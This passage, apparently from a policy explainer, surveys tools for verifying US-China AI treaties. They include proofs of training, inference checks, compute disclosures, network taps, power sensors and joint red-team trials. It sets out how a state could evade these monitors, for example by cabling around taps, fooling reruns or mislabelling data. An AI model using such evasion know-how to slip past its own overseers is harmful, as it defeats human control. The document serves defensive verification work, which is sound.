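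The estimated overhead excludes computing the proofs and comes mostly from making the chips add numbers in the same order every time. At the proving speed that the paper assumes, a proof of one full step would take about 7,200 chip-hours. Ten such proofs would use less than 1 per cent of the compute in a run of 10 million chip-hours, but 300 would use about 22 per cent. The paper therefore combines a few full proofs with many smaller checks, and estimates that proofs would use a fraction of a per cent of the training compute.

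The complete system is only a design, and very little of it exists yet. The paper gives measured slowdowns of 1.6 to 8.2 per cent for repeatable training of a model with 7 billion weights on eight chips, and 1.6 to 3.3 per cent for one way of computing the hashes. Nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward calculation for a complete language model in the chips' own number format, even for a model with a million weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call producing this proof their riskiest step and say that failure could force them to redesign the whole protocol.

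The low overhead may also not hold for every kind of run. With long texts, one part of the backward calculation is 23 to 82 per cent slower when made repeatable. Some ways of splitting a model among the chips in one machine would lose 64 to 89 per cent of their bandwidth. Chips also make errors that nobody notices, perhaps 100 to 1,000 times in a run of 10 million chip-hours, and in training each error affects every later step.

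The design doesn't yet cover training at several sites, reinforcement learning, or mixture-of-experts models, which include several of the largest open models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept would take about three years, so it would arrive around mid-2029 even if the research goes well.

### Should inference come first?

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's plan, recommends starting with inference-only verification and adding verified training later. The best reason for this order is that inference-only verification could be ready sooner. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests that governments could introduce measures such as frequent memory wipes and reruns of outputs within about a year. Any one of these would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and developers might need at least another year to find a way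 around them, assuming AI systems don't greatly speed up the search.

Inference checks would also make a halt to training less costly. According to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), by the blogger David (in Somerville), a treaty signed today would probably require states to shut down their data centres, because the verification tools aren't ready. With working inference checks, the data centres could go back to serving customers.

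Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification to pace frontier AI*, warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into inference-only verification. She says it could support a coordinated global pause, while training verification is arguably harder but would let some training continue. She still sees some use in inference-only checks and doesn't call for a rush into training verification.

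The order of research could therefore affect which agreements are possible. In September the big AI labs endorsed a slower pace, not a halt. If governments want the same but have only inference checks, they may have to choose between banning all training and relying on promises. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the tools have to exist before negotiations begin. If developing a way to verify permitted training takes three years, starting only after inference checks are finished would delay it further.

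Reinforcement learning makes it harder to tell training from inference, because each attempt the model makes at a task during training is ordinary inference. Lambert (2026) says in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* that reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pre-training on balance, and that much of this compute generates these attempts. One recent model, Beam, spent under four weeks in pre-training on 6,144 chips, then four weeks in reinforcement learning on about 10,500, with more than 100 million attempts. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of growing inference compute depend on whether it serves users or supports training inside the lab.

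Since inference checks can't stop hidden chips from learning from these attempts, State B would have to limit how often new weights return to the declared chips. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this limit would have to be strict. It describes a method in which the attempts and the weight updates run at the same time, and the model can learn from attempts by a version 64 updates old. If each update took ten minutes, the declared chips would need new weights only about every 11 hours. With a network cap of 10 megabytes per second, a full copy of a trillion-weight model would still take longer than that to arrive, but a compressed update might arrive in time.

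The same research also helps verification. Training programs and the programs that generate attempts usually round numbers differently, even with the same weights. Shen and colleagues made the two match bit for bit on one DeepSeek model, though this made generating attempts 8.7 per cent slower. An auditor could then rerun attempts exactly if State A recorded the random seed and weight version for each one.

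The two approaches share much of their equipment. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes taps and records designed to serve many kinds of rules. It therefore seems sensible to use inference checks first, as long as some researchers start now on the parts that only training checks need, especially repeatable backward calculations and ways to prove them. Lui's warning is strongest as an argument about funding and attention, since a long research project that starts late can't easily catch up.

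### Rules about data

Checking a cap on operations can't reveal whether a model learned from working cyberattack software. A hash tree lets State A prove that a particular document was in the dataset, but proving that something was absent requires checking the whole dataset. State B could look for an exact copy of a known file by comparing its hash with every document's hash, but this would miss a version with one changed word.

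Under Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design, State A could run an agreed classifier on random documents and prove that it flagged less than a certain share of them. As with audits of answers, if the classifier flagged none of 3,000 sampled documents, it could still flag up to 0.1 per cent of the full dataset. In a dataset of 10 billion documents, that is up to 10 million, more than enough to teach a model a dangerous skill. To find rare material, State A would have to run the classifier on every document, and it could still disguise text that it knew the classifier would catch.

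Rules about sources are easier to check. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves that each example came from a permitted source and that no source exceeded its quota, without showing the examples. ZkAudit, one of the systems in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, lets an auditor ask for the result of any agreed calculation on the committed data. Both depend on the labels being right, so if State A files a stolen document under a permitted source, the proof will still be valid.

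Shavit proposed running such tests inside a sealed cluster. State A confirms that the cluster has no outside connection and no permanent storage, then loads the transcript. The cluster checks the transcript against the earlier hashes and runs State B's tests on a sample of the data, the settings and the finished model. State B learns the results but doesn't see the material.

### What was the run for?

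The purpose of a training run is the hardest thing to check, because nearly identical runs can have opposite purposes. The same problem arises with inference when a company's staff use its model to write code for the next one.

Plans for slowing AI development may depend on distinguishing permitted uses of compute from forbidden ones. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. He argues that nearly every plan short of switching the chips off needs this, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on chips that nobody was monitoring effectively.

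In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) would have the companies record every job's chip-hours, type of chip, user, model, data and kind of work. In their example, research to make models more capable falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute. They concede that a determined company could cheat the basic system, but argue that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

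Rival states would not let each other's auditors read such a database, because it would be a detailed record of the company's research. Software could read it in the audit room instead, and Hausenloy and Li's prototype inspector is an early step toward this. To assign each training job to one of the agreed categories, the software would need the job's code, samples of its data and any related notes. The parties could test the software by secretly adding jobs whose purpose they already know.

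The inspector would still make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 2 per cent of 1,000 permitted jobs a week, the parties would have 20 disputes to settle each week, and settling them might mean showing a person the secrets the inspector was meant to protect. Releasing only the share of compute in each category would avoid most of these disputes. Random mistakes would partly cancel out in these shares, but State A's deliberate disguises would all shift them in the same direction.

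## In what order are the tools expected to mature, and what slows them?

Within months, a company could start reporting how it divides its compute, because that takes only records and auditors. Chips that can count their own operations in a way a rival state would believe may not be common before the 2030s. The other tools fall in between, and several groups have published plans for the order in which to use them.

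### From rough checks to detailed ones

*AI 2040* gives the most explicit sequence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then locate all existing chips, and then move them into data centres that each side can audit. Those data centres would start with inference-only checks and add verified training later, an order that Lui has questioned. The scenario sets the agreement in 2029, but the AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a forecast. The project puts the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 per cent, according to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox.

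According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of the proposal, the verification technology would take one to two years to develop, and the plan would track 98.5 per cent of chips. By the earlier formula for hidden compute, the untracked 1.5 per cent would limit any slowdown of training to a factor of about 67.

Harack and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that states could verify rules for data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics. They were less hopeful about AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where detailed checks would meet severe political resistance, so verification may not extend beyond data centres.

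The table combines these plans with the estimates for individual tools.

| Stage | What State B can check | What State A reveals | What it takes | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute disclosures | How a company divides its compute | Shares by type of work, some project descriptions | Logs and outside auditors | Could start now |
| Chip registry | The number and location of declared chips | The sites and their size | Inspectors and location checks | Now for new chips, later for existing ones |
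| Network caps and memory wipes | That large-scale training is impractical | The amount of traffic | Speed limiters, wiping software | About a year |
| Recorded traffic and reruns | That outputs came from approved models | Hashes and verdicts | Taps and a guarded audit room | One to two years, or "a few" |
| Verified training | That a run kept to its limits | Verdicts or proofs | Repeatable training, new proof software | Mid-2029 for a proof of concept |
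| New chips | Operations counted by the chip itself | Signed totals | Redesigned chips in most data centres | Mid-2032 to late 2034 |

The checks further down the table are more precise, but they don't always require State A to reveal more. A compute disclosure shows a rival how much of a company's fleet is used for research, while a network tap gives the rival only hashes. Much of the engineering work goes into replacing human readers with equipment that releases less.

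All these estimates assume that somebody does the work. Harack and colleagues' "few years" count from the start of a serious effort, and work on new chips has to start first for them to arrive even in the 2030s. The choice of later methods also remains open. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes evaluating records by rerunning them in sealed rooms, and switching to zero-knowledge proofs only if they mature and become the better option.

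### Compute disclosures

Dean and Larsen published a detailed plan for compute disclosures on 17 November 2026, a week after Lifland argued that they should be the first step towards pacing. Each company would keep a database with an entry for every job. An entry always includes the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time, and the other details depend on the work:

- For a research job, the company records its owner, code and datasets, and links to any further jobs or AI agents that it started.
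- For a customer's request, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company will train on the exchange. It also keeps the transcript, unless it has promised the customer not to store any data.
- For a request from its own staff or agents, it keeps a similar record with links to any research jobs that followed.
- For monitoring, such as a program that looks for misuse, it records which work the program was watching.

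The links let an auditor trace a job back to whoever started it, even if one agent launched another. The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and uses AI and human reviewers to sort them into categories. It also estimates how much of its hardware was idle, including spares and racks not yet in use.

In Dean and Larsen's example, research to improve capabilities takes 64 per cent of the compute and serving customers takes 19 per cent. Another 2 per cent serves customers whose exchanges the company later trains on, which brings the total for capabilities to the 66 per cent mentioned earlier. Misuse classifiers and other research take 4 per cent each, and 7 per cent is idle.

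Sorting by purpose helps with reinforcement learning, because a model's attempts at a task would be disclosed as capabilities research if they help train a stronger model. But this relies on somebody describing the purpose honestly.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the figures every two weeks, with the auditor's unresolved questions and an estimate of the error. Each report would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If readers could always recognise a mislabelled project, 30 clean descriptions would show with 95 per cent confidence that no more than about 10 per cent of that compute was mislabelled. A year of reports would contain 780 descriptions and, if all were clean, lower the limit to about 0.4 per cent. But a short description may hide a project's real purpose, and sampling more projects wouldn't solve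 that.

Dean and Larsen estimate that stronger audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent, even when companies have strong reasons to cheat. If the error is 6 per cent of a company's total compute, a company that reported cutting capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent of its compute might really be using 26 per cent. It would still have cut this research by a factor of about 2.5, instead of the 3.3 it reported.

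The same error would be far too large for a ban on training. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, 6 per cent is 12,000 chips, which could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about two and a half days. The 6 per cent figure comes from an argument about possible attacks, so a trial audit might produce a different one.

Lifland would like governments to support the auditors. The auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see matches the reported shares, and that the company isn't using compute they can't see. A company could, for example, rent chips elsewhere or have another company's model do its research. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* noted that outside evaluators already have tight resources and a limited view of how developers build their models.

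Liability would make the disclosures more reliable. Dean and Larsen would first put them into the safety frameworks that California's law SB 53 requires, and later into financial reports or regulation with stronger penalties. They expect executives who could be punished for a false report to investigate their own companies more carefully. Executives might still lie, or staff might hide work from them. A project can also drift from safety into capabilities research without anyone lying.

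Lifland gives a reason to measure research as well as large training runs. If an agreement delays only the runs, researchers will continue to find better methods that pile up unused. A rival might steal these methods in the meantime, and progress could jump when the runs resume.

Disclosures would be much less useful to State B than to a domestic regulator, since State B has little reason to trust an auditor paid by State A's companies. For a treaty, they would probably be most useful as preparation, because companies would have to agree on categories, build the logs and find out which kinds of work are hard to classify. Data from taps or power meters could later be used to check the same logs.

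### How the six layers cover for one another

Baker and colleagues don't give dates for their six layers. The three that depend on people could start soonest, but State A could probably circumvent the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress on a list of open problems. Each layer, if fully developed, should be able to verify an agreement on its own. The last column of the table gives examples of how another layer could help if one fails.

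| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness | Possible cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The closest view of the work | The maker or owner may have tampered with them | Taps and sensors from another supplier |
| Network taps | Can be added to existing chips | State A may lay a cable around them | Power sensors, or the technician who laid the cable |
| Power and other sensors | Reveal little about the work | Cannot identify the model | Reruns of recorded traffic |
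| Whistleblowers | Simple and familiar | The people involved may be few and loyal | The technical layers |
| Interviews | Simple and familiar | Staff may lie | Logs that contradict their answers |
| Intelligence agencies | State B can act alone | Other states can't easily check the evidence | An inspection of the suspected site |

At the sensor layer, besides looking for the rhythm of training, State B would rerun some declared jobs to confirm how much computing they needed. It would then add up the computing for all declared jobs and compare the total with what the meters suggest the chips did. A large gap would need an explanation. Measurements by Kimpson and colleagues showed that a power meter alone leaves room for a lot of hidden work, so this comparison needs other evidence too.

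The chance that a whistleblower exposes a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each insider independently has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, a secret project with 100 insiders has an 87 per cent chance of exposure within the year, and a project with ten has an 18 per cent chance. If AI agents do more of the research, a secret project may need fewer people.

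Baker and colleagues propose narrow channels in which staff report violations to the verification body rather than the public, which would protect other company secrets. State A might threaten potential whistleblowers or their families, so a programme would also need to protect them. Inspectors could interview staff separately and look for contradictions. Better lie detectors might help, though governments could abuse them for other purposes.

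Intelligence agencies can look for hidden data centres without State A's permission, but this also makes their work more hostile. The CIA's infiltration of inspection teams in Iraq gave the Iraqi government a reason to distrust the inspectors. State B may also be unable to show its evidence to other states without exposing a source, but it could use a tip to choose the next inspection site.

Suppose each layer has a 30 per cent chance of catching a particular violation. If they fail independently, two layers together have a 51 per cent chance and all six have an 88 per cent chance:

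*1 − 0.7<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.88*

In the earlier example, State A stood to gain 40 from cheating and lose 100 if caught. Deterring it would require a detection chance above 40 per cent, which two such layers would provide but one would not.

This calculation holds only if the layers fail independently. A flaw in software that the chips, taps and sensors all use could defeat all three at once, leaving a 66 per cent chance from the other layers. A hidden data centre has the same effect, because a device on a known cable can't detect it. Different suppliers and separate inspection teams would make shared failures less likely.

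More layers also produce more false alarms. If each of the six layers has a 5 per cent chance of raising one in a year, there is a 26 per cent chance that at least one will. State B would therefore do better to treat an alarm from one layer as a reason to check the others than as proof of a violation.

### The pilots and what they have left to build

Amodo is building a pilot that combines two tools on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Network taps record the traffic, and DiFR, the check that allows for small rounding differences, compares the record with a rerun. Researchers have mostly tested such tools separately, so the pilot should help show whether a real tap records the data needed for a rerun.

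Amodo has also published a status report on the engineering behind *AI 2040*'s plan for taps and reruns. *Fides*, an open-source project that imitates parts of the system in software, describes the report as grading 17 workstreams: four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. These add up to 18, so at least one count is wrong or one workstream appears twice. Either way, only about a quarter of the workstreams are active.

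Two of the active workstreams, methods for rerunning work and ways around the variation in AI outputs, are software problems. Work has not started on new types of tap or on software for repeatable inference. Work on the wardens that remove hidden messages and on securing the machines that do the reruns is not on track. Memory wipes are graded uncertain, which is consistent with Amodo's own trouble with disks.

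An outside programmer can make progress on some of the workstreams without a data centre. *Fides* has working code that addresses seven of them, tested on simulated records of chip activity. Six others are physical, including optical taps, their installation, shielding and guards, and they require somebody to build equipment and put it into a working facility.

Lucid Computing is testing verification equipment on racks of Nvidia H100 chips inside a research cluster. According to Amodo, a red team (a group that plays the attacker) has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including failures. A government funds the team. This helps because a company that tests its own product can choose attacks the product is likely to survive. A research cluster is still a less demanding setting than a frontier data centre, where thousands of racks run many kinds of work and the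 owner may have a state's resources.

### Why the tools that treaties need come last

Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they were to use, from currently deployable to speculative. Cloud companies' billing records are deployable because the companies already log chip-hours and chip types to charge customers. Classifiers that recognise training are also deployable where the customer cooperates, and one reached 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Securely counting operations on the chip "requires R&D", meaning it is plausible but has no working prototype.

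Ansari found that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are also the least mature. These include on-chip metering, cryptographic proofs of training and enforcement built into chips. Part of the reason is probably that few customers have ever wanted them. A cloud company needs accurate bills, but hardly any buyers want a chip with a meter they can't tamper with.

Progress has been faster where a commercial use exists. Developers have their own reasons to prove which model is running, and Anthropic had committed to a prototype well before it released FlashProve in November.

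Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. If work started now, chips with metering would be widespread between mid-2032 and late 2034. Ansari warns that the opportunity may pass in the meantime, since rules about hardware are easiest to introduce while only a few companies can make advanced chips. *AI 2040* assumes about ten years before untrackable compute becomes feasible. If those ten years began today, the slowest estimate would leave about two years in which metered chips were widespread and untrackable compute was not yet feasible.

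Retrofits would avoid most of this wait, which is why many near-term plans rely on taps and sensors. They depend less on chip designers' cooperation, and Ansari's mismatch applies less to them. But Baker and colleagues expect the strongest taps to need redesigned hardware around the chip. The obstacles Cankaya found for taps between chips, such as the shortage of optical switches, could also cause delays.

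Some AViD participants wanted to avoid retrofits too, because new equipment inside a data centre costs money, takes time and worries the owner's security staff. One proposal would build on proofs of memory erasure, which need mostly software and so would be easier to install. But a machine elsewhere might still respond in place of the one being tested.

Few people work on these problems. About 40 attended the first workshop on verifying AI treaties, according to Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. The AViD workshop in May 2026 drew more than 100, though many of them worked on related subjects. In August, Perrigo (2026) still described a "small group of engineers" in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*. Cankaya says the work on taps especially needs people with experience in networking, hardware, security or starting companies.

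Those engineers also have little access to the data centres where their tools would operate. Cankaya had to guess how much traffic crosses the edge of a frontier data centre, and Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power use of one. Companies could help without revealing weights or prompts, for instance by releasing traffic totals and old power readings or lending researchers a rack.

Engineers also need companies and governments to decide which rules the tools should check. Amodo points out that some tools serve many purposes while others work for only one type of claim. A limiter that allows text but blocks gradients is of little use if the eventual agreement permits training. Until those decisions are made, each engineering group has to guess which rule to design for.

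Baker and colleagues list research problems that money could help solve. These include predicting how much power an honest job should use on a given cluster, detecting code written to fool a rerun, and building small clusters that both sides can guard. They suggest seeking funding from governments' AI safety institutes, philanthropists or the US defence research agency DARPA, and holding public contests to break the results.

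The cost of the equipment looks like a less serious obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware for *AI 2040*'s plan would cost several billion dollars at most, and that the equipment would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. Spread over the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counted, $5 billion would be about $250 a chip.

### How rivals could come to trust the same tool

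A successful test by State A's engineers won't convince State B, which may suspect them of hiding a flaw. Amodo names two nuclear programmes as models for AI. The first, Project Vela, was an American effort, begun in 1959, to detect nuclear explosions. It paid for satellites and a worldwide network of seismometers, which the United States could use without Soviet permission.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 dealt with trust more directly. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in 1974 to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons, but the treaty had not entered into force, partly because they disagreed about how to measure the explosions. American officials preferred to bury a cable close to the bomb and estimate the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable from one end. Soviet officials preferred seismometers, which were less intrusive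 and could be much further away.

In August 1988 Soviet scientists brought their instruments to the test site in Nevada, and in September American scientists took theirs to the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk. Both teams measured an explosion at each site with their own equipment, so they could compare the methods on the same event. A new protocol allowed both methods, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

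AI researchers could copy much of this. The two states might start with a small data centre that runs only public models, so that neither risks exposing secrets. Each would install its own taps and sensors and record the same work. American export controls might restrict which chips they could use in China, but many questions about taps can be studied without the newest chips.

Nobody in the 1988 nuclear experiment was trying to disguise the size of the explosions. A useful AI test would have to include attempts at concealment, by letting Chinese engineers try to hide a training run from American equipment and then reversing the roles.

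A team that finds a weakness might keep it secret and use it after the agreement is signed. But the other side could exploit the same weakness, so reporting it would also protect the state that found it. States could strengthen the motive to report by using identical equipment in both countries. Independent red teams would also help, since they gain more from publishing a flaw than from keeping it secret.

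*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) discusses joint development, including how the two countries could carry out research on verification that both would trust. The paper has Chinese and Western authors and draws on earlier cooperation between the two countries. It groups the options into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and treats these as complementary.

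Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements will take more research, testing and contact with governments and industry. Their paper is part of a dialogue between scholars, so it doesn't commit either government to anything. It does show that researchers from both countries can agree on a common set of options, which they would need before starting a joint experiment.

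### Starting before the tools are ready

The best argument for using imperfect tools early is that some faults appear only in practice. Kimpson's power monitor raised too few alarms in 8.8 hours to estimate its false-alarm rate for a large site, and nobody knows which mismatches a real audit would produce most often. A trial could help answer both questions before a treaty depends on the result. Harack and colleagues also expect early research and policy to lower the cost of later agreements and reduce states' worries about security.

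A crisis could leave little time to test the tools. Baker and colleagues point to the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which even rivals cooperated fairly quickly. If a serious AI accident had a similar effect, governments would have to use whatever tools existed at the time.

State B might trust a weak tool too much. Suppose it starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that State A is cheating, and believes its equipment would detect cheating 95 per cent of the time. After a year without an alarm, its suspicion would fall to about 1 per cent. But if the equipment really detects only 30 per cent of violations, the correct figure is about 15 per cent. State B might then cut its intelligence budget or accept stricter limits on its own AI because of reassurance that the evidence doesn't support.

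State A may know the tool's real strength better than State B does, because it houses the equipment and can practise evading it. Kimpson's silent failures show that a broken monitor can appear to work. An immature tool can also harm State A, for instance if a tap leaks customer data.

These risks are much smaller when the commitments are modest. An audit with an error of 6 per cent is accurate enough to check a pledge to cut research compute by two thirds, and a speed limiter that engineers have tested only on small models could support a temporary pause if inspectors and intelligence agencies were also watching. Relying on either alone for a permanent ban would be reckless.

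In 1963, the nuclear powers banned nuclear tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect them from a distance. They left out underground tests, partly because Washington and Moscow couldn't agree on the number of inspections. An AI agreement could likewise begin with chip counts and disclosures and add a ban on undeclared training once red teams from both sides had tried and failed to hide a run.

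Waiting for that result is also risky. The AI Futures Project expects companies to build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. At the shorter end of that range, taps and reruns might not be ready, and verified training and new chips would still be years away. Governments might then have to choose between trusting equipment they had barely tested and shutting data centres down until they could test it.
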